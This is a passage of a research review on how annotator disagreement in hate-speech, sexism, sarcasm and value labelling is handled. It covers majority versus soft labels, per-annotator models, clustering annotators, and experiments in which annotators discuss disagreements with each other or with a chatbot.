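People who had misread a post would probably have highlighted different words, so this is good evidence against misreading as the main cause. It is weaker evidence of a difference in values, because a hurried worker can highlight an obvious slur and then pick one of the two harmful labels almost at random. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three labels per post are too few to separate a considered judgment from a slip.

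*What Majority Labels Hide* allows a more direct check. Researchers collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not sexist. The annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments. The researchers also slipped 96 comments they had already labelled into later batches, and annotators repeated their own label 93.4% of the time on average.

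This gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement slips could cause. If slips were random, an annotator with that record would slip on about 3.4% of comments, since either of the two labels could be the mistaken one. Three such annotators with identical views would then disagree on about 10% of comments. The actual figure was more than three times as high. The estimate is crude, because slips are probably more common on difficult comments and annotators may have remembered some of their earlier answers, but it suggests that most of the disagreement was stable. The annotators also differed in how readily they used the label. One of the Moroccans called 33% of comments sexist and another 55%.

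### What models learn from a two-to-one vote

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT, a small, older language model that researchers often use to classify text. They trained the first on majority labels and the second on soft labels, which are the shares of the vote, so a two-to-one split becomes 67% and 33%. The third modelled individual annotators.

That last design comes from Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*. Most of the network learns from everyone's labels, but each annotator has a separate output, called a head, that learns only from that person's labels. They chose this design partly because majority labels can be inconsistent. For example, when different people label different posts, three strict annotators may condemn a joke while three lenient ones accept a nearly identical one. On seven subjective tasks, their models matched or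 outperformed the models used for comparison. Disagreement among the heads also tracked disagreement among people better than the usual measures of model uncertainty did.

The same design did worse on contested posts in HateXplain. The percentages for unanimous and contested posts show how often each model's answer matched the majority label.

| Trained on | Unanimous posts | Contested posts | Gap | Average confidence when wrong on borderline posts |
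|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.2 points | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 22.5 points | 65% |
| Individual annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 28.1 points | 50% |

On the borderline posts alone, the models trained on majority and soft labels were about 60% accurate, and the model of individual annotators was 55% accurate. The model of individual annotators did worst on contested posts that the majority had labelled offensive, where its accuracy was 25%, compared with 45% for the model trained on majority labels.

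A model that captured minority views well would have a low match with two-to-one majorities, so a low match isn't necessarily a fault. Each model's agreement with the outvoted worker is more revealing. The model trained on majority labels agreed with that worker 29% of the time, and the model of individual annotators did so 31% of the time. Modeling individual annotators therefore captured less of the majority's view and almost no more of the minority's.

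This may be because Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the predictions of the model's 106 heads. If 30 heads give a 100% probability that a post is hate speech and 76 give a 100% probability that it is merely offensive, the average favours "offensive" by 72% to 28%, and the final label leaves out the minority view, as it would in a majority vote. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They scored only the average, so their results can't show whether the individual heads had learned to predict their annotators' judgements. Some heads also had very little training data, as few as 50 posts. The averaged model did at least have lower confidence in its mistakes, and Muhumuza and colleagues suggest sending low-confidence posts to a human reviewer.

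The Arabic study supports the idea that the heads needed more data. Each of its heads was trained on more than 1,400 comments, and its models of individual annotators predicted majority labels about as well as models trained only on those labels. Soft labels mostly made the models less certain overall. This brought predictions closer to the annotators' split on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but made predictions on unanimous comments worse in six of the eight.

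None of the models could reliably identify contested comments. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the best model picked the contested one 67% of the time, compared with 59% for a simple program that looks only at which words occur and 50% for guessing. A team that throws away the individual labels therefore can't rely on a model to recover where people disagreed.

### When agreeing with a person counts as an error

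The Arabic study also shows how majority labels distort the evaluation of a finished model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the models trained on majority labels disagreed with the majority label on 30–45% of contested comments, but on only 9–23% of unanimous ones. An annotator picked at random would also disagree with it on a third of the contested comments, because one of the three annotators is always in the minority.

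Some of these errors were therefore agreements with the outvoted annotator. When the researchers sorted a sample of errors by hand, they found 19 comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but that the majority had labelled not sexist. One of the three annotators had labelled 14 of those 19 sexist, so a model that flagged those 14 agreed with that annotator but was scored as wrong.

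Other errors can't be excused this way. GPT-5.6 Terra often flagged religious advice about modest dress. The sample included 35 such comments that it flagged and the smaller models didn't, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of them not sexist. With individual labels, researchers can distinguish this kind of mistake from a defensible minority judgment, which they can't do with a single accuracy score.

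### Who gets outvoted

Munir and colleagues reviewed papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and conclude that majority voting is one of the main places where demographic discrimination occurs in annotation. They argue that it silences minorities, especially in subjective tasks such as judging toxicity, and that the remaining view is typically Western, white and male. Common measures of agreement add to the problem because a team can improve its score by removing annotators who dissent.

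They cite a figure from jury learning, a system that models each annotator and lets a developer choose what kinds of people sit on a simulated panel. Changing the panel altered 14% of toxicity decisions. They also cite research in which 42% of experiments dropped small demographic categories during data preparation, which removes some views before any vote.

The review documents a widespread and serious criticism, but it doesn't measure how often voting harms a particular group. Munir and colleagues sorted papers by theme and didn't pool the papers' results. A paper could also pass their first filter by using a term such as "epistemic justice", which critics of majority voting are more likely to use than its defenders. The jury-learning result also implies that 86% of decisions stayed the same. Researchers can't use HateXplain to measure harm to particular groups because it contains no demographic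 information about its annotators.

### Grouping annotators who agree

Belay and colleagues tested a five-step method for clustering annotators on 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. The datasets cover sentiment, emotion and hate speech recognition.

1. For each pair of annotators, find the texts that both labelled and measure their agreement.
2. Subtract the agreement from one to get a distance.
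3. Group the annotators by these distances with k-means.
4. Within each group, take a majority vote on each text, with an extra annotator to break ties.
5. Train models to predict each group's labels, then take a majority vote over the predictions.

The usual measure of agreement in the first step is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which the two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of texts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. For emotions, where one text can have several labels, Belay and colleagues used the same overlap formula that Muhumuza and colleagues applied to highlighted words.

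They tried three ways of predicting the groups' labels and compared each with a model trained on majority labels. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and weight rare and common labels equally.

| Task | Majority labels | Separate model per group | One model, one output layer | One model, an output layer per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (12 languages) | 42.7 | 50.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
| Emotion (14 languages) | 45.1 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
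| Hate speech (13 languages) | 61.2 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.9 |

The algorithm grouped people in only 15 of the datasets, so not all of these gains can be credited to clustering. In the other datasets, the same few people had labelled every text, and Belay and colleagues treated each person as a group of one. Some of the largest gains come from those datasets. With three annotators per dataset and no clustering, the score rose from 21.0 to 89.7 on isiZulu hate speech and from 19.2 to 69.9 on Kinyarwanda sentiment.

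Several of the majority-vote models also seem to have learned almost nothing. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of the texts are neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would score 26.5, the same as the majority-vote model. The same calculation gives 23.7 for Nigerian Pidgin, where the model scored 23.5, and 19.0 for Kinyarwanda, where it scored 19.2. Belay and colleagues used the same training settings throughout and note that different tasks may need different ones. Part of the improvement over majority voting may therefore reflect the majority-vote models' failed training rather than the loss of annotators' perspectives.

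Grouping annotators helped on the 15 datasets where it took place. The version with an output layer per group averaged 64, compared with 57 for the same design with an output layer per annotator and just over 50 for majority labels. Most of the advantage over modelling each annotator separately came from three sentiment datasets. On the 11 emotion and hate speech datasets, grouping added only about 1.5 points.

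A more basic problem is that the evaluation counted a prediction as correct if it matched the majority label. Suppose one group recognises a certain kind of insult as hate speech and the other two don't. Even if a model predicted all three groups' labels perfectly, the final vote would still be "not hate speech" and would count as correct. The results therefore show that clustering can help predict the majority label, but not whether it preserves minority views.

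Developers could preserve such views by keeping the separate predictions for each group. To test this, researchers would have to score each group's predictions against its own members' labels, which could be difficult where a group has labelled few texts. One of the three Nigerian Pidgin groups had labelled only about 11% of the training texts, so the model had to predict the group's labels for the rest.

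### Predicting people from a description of their values

Agreement scores can group annotators without showing what they have in common. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to describe this with value profiles. A value profile is a short text about the values that might explain a person's ratings, such as "high tolerance for offensive language". One language model writes the profile from a sample of the person's ratings, and another uses only the profile to predict how that person rated other items.

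To judge the profiles, they measured how much each kind of information about a person reduced prediction error. Suppose the error is 1.00 when the model has no information about the person, 0.90 when it is given the sample of ratings, and 0.93 when it is given the profile. The profile has then kept 70% of the useful information in the ratings. On four large datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70%. Demographic details usually helped very little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where a full set of them predicted people's answers better than profiles did.

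They then used the profiles to group people. From 100 candidate profiles, the program looks for the set *C* of *k* profiles that predicts everyone best when each person gets whichever profile suits them:

$$\min_{|C|=k} \sum_i \min_{v \in C} L(i,v), \qquad L(i,v) = -\sum_j \log p(y_{ij} \mid x_j, v)$$

*L* is small when profile *v* assigns high probability to the ratings *y* that person *i* gave to items *x*. A rating adds 0.11 to the total if the profile gives it a 90% probability, and 1.20 if the profile gives it 30%. Unlike Belay and colleagues' method, this one works even if no two people rated the same item.

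The resulting groups predicted ratings better than the most useful single demographic trait. In the DICES chatbot safety ratings, two profile groups predicted better than a division by country. Four groups predicted better than a division by religiosity in a hate speech dataset and a division by ideology in the political survey. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, describes the groups as far more predictive than demographic groups of the same size.

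In DICES, one of the two profiles combined a high tolerance for offensive language with a narrow definition of toxicity, and the other was sensitive to potential harm. When the researchers allowed four groups, each had a similar mix of demographic backgrounds. A team that recruited a panel balanced by age and country might therefore still miss the difference that mattered most. In the political survey, however, the program's groups largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives, although it had no data on anyone's political leaning.

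This is some evidence against CALMA's criticism of automated clustering, because the software found groups that predict new judgments and described them in ordinary words. It did less well on the hate speech data, where using a few groups preserved much less of the useful information.

The descriptions may be wrong. Sorensen and colleagues call profiles guesses and warn that several sets of values could produce the same ratings. For example, Amira, who objected to answers that used only American evidence, would fit both "wants evidence from several countries" and "distrusts American institutions". Her ratings alone don't give a program enough information to determine which profile is right, but Amira could easily explain. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could edit their own profiles or develop them in an interview. They leave for future work how well people feel the profiles represent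 them.

### Five ways to train on the same disagreement

Most of these experiments tested how well a model predicts labels. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement affect a language model's own answers. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. On average, about three people rated each of 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

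The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version with DPO. The table shows how much less toxic the trained models' answers were than those of the untrained models.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | −0.146 |
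| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than a majority vote did. The difference between the two methods (0.084) was more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's (0.035).

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging worked about as well as keeping every rating, and an average hides who disagreed just as a majority vote does. The advantage of averaging over majority voting may be that it reflects how strongly people felt. If three people rate an answer 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. Majority voting also works poorly on a five-point scale, since ratings of 1, 3 and 4 have no majority. The result for unanimous ratings may be weak simply because only about 15% of the answers had them.

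A model can become less toxic without preserving minority views. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers by a single standard of toxicity. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the participants had no common standard, and men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. A model used as a judge can also agree more with some people than with others. In the Arabic study, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83–85% of the time with two of the Moroccan annotators, but only 73% of the time with the one who was least likely to call a comment sexist. Ali and colleagues would have needed to show the new answers to people who held a minority view to find out whether the models had preserved it.

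### What stored labels leave out

Ali and colleagues tried to make sure that everyone meant the same thing. According to the extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), participants first read a definition of each quality, without examples. Toxicity meant "rudeness, disrespect, threats, or attacks on particular cultural, racial, or gender groups", which leaves unclear whether rudeness to a single person counts. The researchers also removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, rushing or giving suspiciously uniform ratings. Removing them makes carelessness less likely but doesn't show how the remaining participants read the definition.

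The same uncertainty affects the borderline posts in HateXplain. Two workers highlight the same slur, but one chooses "hate speech" and the other chooses "offensive". We can't tell from the labels and highlighted words whether they share a definition and disagree about how serious the slur is, or whether one thinks hate speech has to call for violence while the other thinks any slur qualifies.

Muhumuza and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different thresholds, and propose replacing the two labels with a scale of harm from one to five. They predict that annotators would then disagree less, which is easy to test. If the workers instead had different definitions, a scale might only hide the confusion, because two people could both choose "three" for unrelated reasons.

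Stored labels also can't show what an annotator would have said to someone who disagreed. The Arabic annotators usually repeated their judgments, but nobody had given them a reason to reconsider. The annotator who was alone in labelling a comment sexist might have noticed an allusion that the other two missed, and the others might have changed their labels if they had heard about it. Or all three might have understood the allusion and still disagreed. The annotators could choose between only two labels, so the dataset doesn't record which part of the comment they disagreed about.

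## Experiments in which annotators discussed their disagreements

Several research teams have shown annotators the reasons given by people who disagreed with them, and recorded who changed their mind. Most of these experiments used questions with a correct answer, such as whether a sentence implies that someone lived in a country. These questions aren't about values, but they let researchers check whether exchanging reasons made annotators more accurate or only made them agree more.

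### Written counterarguments

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested a version with no conversation. Crowd workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a named person had lived in a named place. The rules weren't obvious, since a national official counted as having lived in the country, but someone who worked in a city didn't count as having lived there. Workers explained their answer in writing, then read an argument for the opposite answer that another worker had written earlier, and could change their minds.

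One sentence mentioned Bush and "his secretary of state". A good explanation was that someone with a secretary of state must be a national official, so the rule applied. A weaker one was just "He was president", which relied on knowledge from outside the sentence.

Workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time, while those who also explained and reconsidered their answers were right 71% of the time. More than half of that gain came before anyone read a counterargument, since the second group's first answers were already 66% correct. Having to write a justification may have made people more careful, or less careful workers may have quit when they saw the extra work. Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out the second explanation, although dropout was similar in the two groups.

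The full system reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for majority voting and 64% for a method that weights workers by estimated reliability. Because most workers misread the same sentences, hiring more voters barely helped, as jury theorems predict for misleading items.

However, in an early prototype, bad arguments misled almost as many workers as good arguments corrected. Drapeau and colleagues therefore kept only workers whose explanations scored as complex on a readability formula, and these workers were right 78% of the time after reconsidering. A team that labels values should hesitate to copy this filter, since it selects for an educated writing style.

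In a further test, some workers read counterarguments that the researchers had written. These changed 46% of answers, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers. Skilled writing made the arguments more persuasive, but the changed answers were no more likely to be correct. Nobody could detect this problem on a value question, because there would be no answer key.

The choice of sentences also limits the result. The correct answer was "yes" for all 20, so every mistake was a failure to draw an inference that the rules allowed. Arguments might help less when annotators are tempted to infer too much.

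Reading and writing arguments added a modest amount of time. The median worker needed 25 minutes for 20 sentences, compared with 15 for answering alone. Workers earned five cents for each step, plus five-cent bonuses for good arguments and for correct answers after reconsidering.

### From counterarguments to conversation

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argued in *Revolt* that complete guidelines are often too hard to write, even for concepts that seem simple, and that screening out "poor" workers doesn't help when the guidelines are the problem. They proposed letting workers organise the items first and settling the definition afterwards. CALMA's participants did something similar when they grouped and defined their own labels.

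*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) added live conversation. Its software paired workers who had given opposite answers to the same kind of question about where people had lived, and they argued in a chat window. Workers first had to pass a test on the rules and learn to recognise a good argument. Their average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for workers who read a single written counterargument. The samples were small, with 38 workers in the discussions and 12 in the comparison group.

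A discussion took about 225 seconds of working time, roughly 17 times as long as a written counterargument (about 14 seconds), and produced two and a half times the gain. Chen and colleagues paid 50 cents per discussion and set their rates to come to about $7 an hour. They recommend the method only for difficult or high-stakes items, and think many labelling projects would do better to spend the money on more labels.

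They also ran a word game in which twelve workers chose the one word related to some clues but not to others. Accuracy rose from 67% to 99%. The researchers had checked that each question had a single best answer, and workers earned a bonus if they chose it as their final answer.

The transcripts are more relevant to value annotation than the accuracy figures, because the researchers recorded why people changed their answers. In the task about where people had lived, 79% of changes happened because an argument convinced someone, 18% because someone learned a rule, and 3% because the pair agreed on what a concept in the question meant. In the word game, which defined "related" only loosely, agreeing on a meaning accounted for 28% of changes. Conversation did more to clarify meanings when the instructions left them open. Free-text value labels such as "biased" are even more open to interpretation,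 which is a reason to expect a larger effect with them, though neither task tested this.

### Groups of three with one dissenter

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, ran a larger experiment and didn't require workers to agree. They recruited 316 crowd workers in the United States for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. In the other, they decided whether a sentence from MicroTalk showed that a person had lived or died in a place. The experiment had four stages, which started an hour apart.

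1. Working alone, each person labelled ten texts, highlighted the evidence, and predicted whether other people would agree.
2. The software formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. Members explained their labels in a text chat, under invented names such as "Joyful Joliot".
3. The groups returned for a second round, in which each member had to write at least one more comment. Each then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable", and said what had caused the disagreement.
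4. Members saw each other's final choices and answered a short survey about why the disagreement had or hadn't ended.

This design protected dissent in several ways. Workers could not copy another member's final choice, and those with few disagreements received extra texts to label, so agreeing did not save them work. The "irresolvable" option is also unusual. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) notes that even courses in which students annotate subjective material tend to use discussion to reach agreement, and seldom to explore why people differ.

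The pay, however, gave workers a substantial reason to agree. They earned $1 per stage and $2 for finishing all four, or about $6 an hour. They could also earn 50 cents for each case in which the whole group chose the correct expert answer. That answer could be "irresolvable", but the group earned no bonus unless all its members chose it.

About 78% of the workers completed all four stages, and 13% left after the first. The researchers discarded 110 of the 418 groups because too few members remained or because the dissenter had left and there was no disagreement to discuss. Of the remaining 308 groups, 102 had shrunk to two people with opposite views. Similar losses are likely in any study that spreads discussions over several sessions.

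Workers disagreed more about sarcasm in the reviews than about places in the sentences. The average level of disagreement was equivalent to a split of about 72% to 28% on the reviews and 85% to 15% on the sentences. The difference was partly deliberate, because the researchers had picked reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two.

### Which disagreements ended

Schaekermann and colleagues counted a disagreement as resolved if every remaining member chose the same one of the two labels. They don't give an overall resolution rate, but they used logistic regression to find out which features of a group or text made resolution more or less likely. In this kind of model, a feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the odds of resolution by *e*ᵇ:

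$$\frac{P(\text{resolved})}{P(\text{unresolved})} = e^{\,b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots}$$

The coefficient for "this case is subjective" was −2.16, so the odds of resolution were multiplied by about 0.12 if every member of a group gave that reason instead of none. The table applies each coefficient to an imaginary group that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of resolving its disagreement.

| Feature of the group | Chance of resolution |
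|---|---|
| Every member thinks the answer depends on personal taste | 10% |
| Every member blames a fuzzy definition | 19% |
| Every member thinks the text contains contradictory evidence | 19% |
| All members write equally much, instead of one writing almost nothing | 18% |
| Two members face one, instead of one facing one | 34% |

These figures are rough. The margin of error for the first runs from about 2% to 37%. The researchers also let the software choose which features to keep, which tends to make those features look stronger than they are.

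The last row may simply reflect that three people have to agree instead of two. The other rows are harder to interpret because members named the cause of a disagreement *after* discussing it, so they might have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it. The model therefore describes unresolved disagreements better than it predicts them.

Once the model took account of the reasons people gave, groups were slightly more likely to agree about a review in the sarcasm task than about a sentence in the task about places, although the difference could be due to chance. Comments in the survey, however, suggest that sarcasm was harder to agree on. One worker in the task about places wrote that the group could "refer to the definition" of having lived somewhere, which made the answer clear. Others complained that they had no instructions on what counts as sarcastic.

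Discussion also seems to have changed what people thought they were disagreeing about. Beforehand, 49% of workers who answered the question about places expected missing context to cause disagreement, but afterwards only 24% blamed it. After discussing the reviews, 43% blamed a fuzzy definition of sarcasm, which hadn't stood out as a difference between the tasks before. The comparison is imperfect because only workers who expected disagreement answered the earlier question. Still, people who learn they have been using different definitions have moved somewhat closer to meta-agreement, even if their labels stay the same.

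### When one person does most of the talking

Groups with more equal participation resolved their disagreements less often, which surprised the researchers. People usually regard balanced participation as a sign of a good discussion. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of resolution when its quietest member writes 10 words and its most talkative writes 40. If the quietest member wrote 30 words instead, the chance would fall to 32%.

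Perhaps one member knew the rule and explained it, so the others had little to add, or perhaps one member wore the others down. The causation might even be reversed, since people who remain unconvinced keep writing, so a lasting disagreement would produce a balanced transcript.

When groups resolved a disagreement about a sentence with a known answer, those with lopsided discussions were more likely to have settled on the correct label. This fits a well-informed member better than a bully. However, the result was barely statistically significant, and a word count doesn't show whether the talkative member was the dissenter or part of the majority.

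The researchers had no such check for sarcasm. A group would produce a unanimous label and an uneven chat whether it had learned from one member or given in to them. Value annotations have the same problem. It is probably worse in a workshop, because this experiment used pseudonyms and text chat, which hid participants' ages, accents and jobs and so limited the influence of status that worried Sanders.

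An organiser who makes sure that everyone speaks should therefore expect fewer unanimous endings, but that isn't a reason to let one person dominate.

### Accuracy and the pull of the majority

To test whether discussion itself improved accuracy, the researchers ran two comparison groups on the 25 sentences with known answers. In one, 24 workers only reconsidered their labels. In the other, 26 workers saw how their group had split but could not discuss it. Neither group scored detectably higher than workers' first answers, whereas the workers who had talked scored significantly higher than both groups.

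This is better evidence that discussion helps than the MicroTalk experiment provides, because it separates the effect of exchanging reasons from the effects of taking a second look and knowing that others disagree. But its comparison groups were so small that they could miss a modest benefit from reconsidering alone. The researchers also left out every answer of "irresolvable", so a worker who gave up on the hardest sentences could score higher without having learned anything.

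Schaekermann and colleagues then looked at 136 groups that had initially split two to one. About half ended with everyone on the majority's side. The test result they report is consistent with either 73 or 63 groups ending this way. They take this as evidence that their procedure discourages groupthink, the tendency to go along with the group.

That conclusion is too strong. The other half combines groups that the dissenter won over with groups that never agreed, so the result would look the same if no dissenter had persuaded anyone. The researchers also didn't run discussions without the "irresolvable" option, so they can't credit their procedure with the result. The figure is still important for minority views. A majority vote would have overruled the dissenter in all 136 groups, but after two rounds of discussion, everyone agreed with the initial majority in only about half of them.

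The researchers published the chats and labels, and a later team has compared a Socratic chatbot with this dataset.

### What carries over to values

Annotators in these experiments judged whether a review was sarcastic or whether somebody had lived in France, which are not questions about values. The gains in accuracy are the finding that applies least to value annotation, because measuring accuracy requires an answer key. Value annotation has none, so if an annotator changes an answer's label from "patronising" to "balanced" after a discussion, the change can't be counted as a correction.

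Labeling sarcasm is closer to value annotation, because sarcasm has no agreed definition and readers rely on their own sense of tone. But a reviewer either meant a review sarcastically or didn't, so the question has a correct answer even if nobody can check it. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot should give tenants more space aren't guessing what someone meant.

The results about definitions are more useful. Groups that blamed a fuzzy definition were among the least likely to agree, probably because Schaekermann's workers could only choose a label. They weren't asked to write a better definition of sarcasm and couldn't split the label in two. CALMA's participants could do both, so the result may not count against CALMA, even though Soni and colleagues recommend dialogue because it clarifies what people mean.

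The researchers' definition of a resolved case also works poorly for values, because it includes cases where someone gave in and excludes cases where people came to understand each other but still disagreed. Rizvi reports that working together increased annotators' understanding of one another's perspectives, which counting matching labels would not measure.

### Having discussants write the guidelines

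Discussing every item is expensive, and some items don't need it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing the slips and unclear guidelines that cause some disagreements, but recording the disagreements that come from people's beliefs and experience. The two kinds are hard to tell apart before anyone has talked. In Schaekermann's experiment, workers had trouble predicting even whether people would disagree. Their predictions were 61% accurate for the sentences, where guessing would give 50%, and no better than chance for the reviews.

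*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents a way to measure two kinds of uncertainty from the labels alone. Each annotator marks the range of ratings they find acceptable instead of giving a single rating. A wide range means the annotator is unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. Narrow ranges in different places on the scale mean the annotators are sure but disagree.

If the scale runs from 0 to 1, *w*ᵢ is the width of annotator *i*'s range and *o*ᵢⱼ is the length that it shares with annotator *j*'s, the two scores for *n* annotators are

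$$M_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i, \qquad M_d = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i}\left(\frac{o_{ij}}{w_i} - w_j\right)$$

The last term corrects for wide ranges overlapping by chance. If one person marks 0.1 to 0.3 and another marks 0.7 to 0.9, their ambiguity is low (0.2) and their disagreement is positive (0.2), so they agree less than chance would predict. If both mark 0.2 to 0.8, ambiguity rises to 0.6 and disagreement falls to −0.4. Discussion might help the first pair, but the second pair probably needs more information about the item.

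Chen and Zhang tried this on 50 pairs of words, which annotators rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which they rated for toxicity. To provide context, the researchers showed new annotators an example sentence for each word or the comment that the author was replying to. For the discussions, they had separate groups of two or three people talk about an item and then write a guideline for future annotators. After merging duplicates, the researchers added six guidelines to the instructions for the word task and five to those for the toxicity task. New annotators then rated the items with these instructions.

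This experiment comes closer than the others to testing clarity of meaning, because the people who applied the guidelines had not taken part in the discussion. Annotators who have seen each other's answers can agree out of deference. *DeliChess* (2026) reports that trainee annotators' agreement with a set of reference labels rose from 65% to 92% after they had seen those labels, and warns against treating the second figure as independent agreement.

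The guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for word pairs and 11% for toxicity on the tenth of items that had divided annotators most. That tenth was only five of the 50 items, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. Context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the same items, which provides a partial check on this effect. Across all items, however, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly.

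The guidelines suggest this is because a group can resolve its own dispute with a sentence that doesn't help anyone else. One guideline, "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", is clear but covers few comments, and under it, statements about policy aren't toxic even if some people find them demeaning. Another was that condescending statements are likely to be toxic, but annotators can still disagree about what is condescending.

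For the word pairs that had caused the most disagreement, the guidelines also made individual annotators less sure. Chen and Zhang think the annotators had begun to consider meanings they had previously overlooked. If so, some of the annotators' earlier certainty was unjustified, and the increase in ambiguity was an improvement.

Finally, the researchers simulated a targeted approach that added context to the most ambiguous items and guidelines to the most disputed ones, and kept the original ratings for the rest. Both kinds of uncertainty fell on average, but the decreases were not statistically significant. Targeting is a sensible way to save money, but it still lacks good evidence. The savings could be considerable, since each of the 40 people in the discussions earned $20 for an hour spent discussing ten items. The 11 guidelines cost at least $800, not counting bonuses or the time of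 the person who matched the groups.

### Predicting disputes about values

To measure disagreement, several people must first label each item. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict disagreement about values from the text being labelled. Annotators had read short arguments on controversial topics and chosen the values behind them from a list. In an argument that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas, one annotator saw a concern for equality, while another saw achievement and personal security.

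The researchers used eight common values and the four annotators whose labelled arguments overlapped most. They first trained models to predict each person's labels and looked for differences between the predictions, but this did worse than random guessing. They then trained models to predict disagreement directly. The best, based on a small Llama model, had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for guessing. F1 combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of relevant cases it finds.

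Homayounirad and colleagues suggest, among other uses, that a moderator could use such a model to decide which arguments need extra questions. But the model did worst on the values that divided annotators most, where a moderator would most want help. It was also trained on annotations from only four people, all from Western backgrounds, and might fail to flag an argument that would divide a more varied group. And since the model doesn't predict why people will disagree, somebody would still have to ask them.

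### Questioning people whose reasons don't fit their choices

A person's answers can also conflict with each other. Someone might support a subsidy for solar panels and mention only that it saves money, while most supporters justify it by sustainability. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) propose in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* that software look for such conflicts and question those people first.

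They tested the idea on a consultation about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of 1,376 residents had divided 100 points among six options, and 876 had written a reason for at least one choice. The software ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness and protecting the landscape, once from a person's points and once from that person's written reasons. It then measured the distance between the two rankings. Each pair of values ranked in opposite orders added two to the distance, and each pair tied in only one ranking added one. With five values, the distance could range from 0 to 20.

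The researchers simulated the residents' answers to the questions using labels that four annotators had already given to the written reasons, and trained the software on these answers. Choosing the people with the largest conflicts worked no better than choosing people at random.

The distance measure may have been at fault. The average distance was 8, so conflicts were too common to single anyone out. The method also tended to select people who had written little, because a short comment mentions few values and leaves the rest tied. Asking these people to say more is still reasonable.

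A different result from the same project is stronger evidence for asking people what they value. Two evaluators who knew the consultation well read residents' choices and written reasons, and judged which of two values mattered more to each resident. They agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons that both were able to make. The researchers had picked difficult comparisons, on which their own methods gave different answers.

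## Experiments with AI as questioner, mediator or delegate

Asking people what they value takes time, and bringing several together to talk takes longer. A language model is always available, so researchers have tried using one to question annotators, draft statements that a group can accept, and speak on a person's behalf. But much of the benefit of dialogue comes from hearing someone use the same word to mean something different, and a person who talks only to software may never hear this.

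### A chatbot that asks for reasons

Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, had annotators discuss their labels with a chatbot instead of each other. They used two tasks from Schaekermann and colleagues' group discussions: judging whether a review is sarcastic and whether a sentence links a person to a place. Each of 133 crowd workers labelled one text for each task alone, discussed both labels with the chatbot, and could then change them or choose "not sure".

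The chatbot ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model long since surpassed by newer ones. The researchers instructed it to follow the Socratic method, stay neutral and not use outside knowledge. It asked workers for their evidence, questioned gaps in their reasoning, and either invited them to revise the label or approved it.

One exchange shows how such questions can clarify a label. A worker labelled a review sarcastic, partly because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". The chatbot asked whether a plain title expressing dislike would have changed the worker's mind. The worker said yes, because the sarcasm lay in the play on words. Somebody labelling the next review could apply that reason, but would get little help from the label "sarcastic" alone.

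Khadar and colleagues compared their results with the data from the earlier group discussions.

| | After the chatbot | After group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their label (places) | 24% | 8% |
| Changed their label (sarcasm) | 6% | 11% |
| Accuracy before and after (places) | 54% → 65% | 47% → 49% |
| "Very sure" before and after (both tasks) | 58% → 85% | 66% → 66% |

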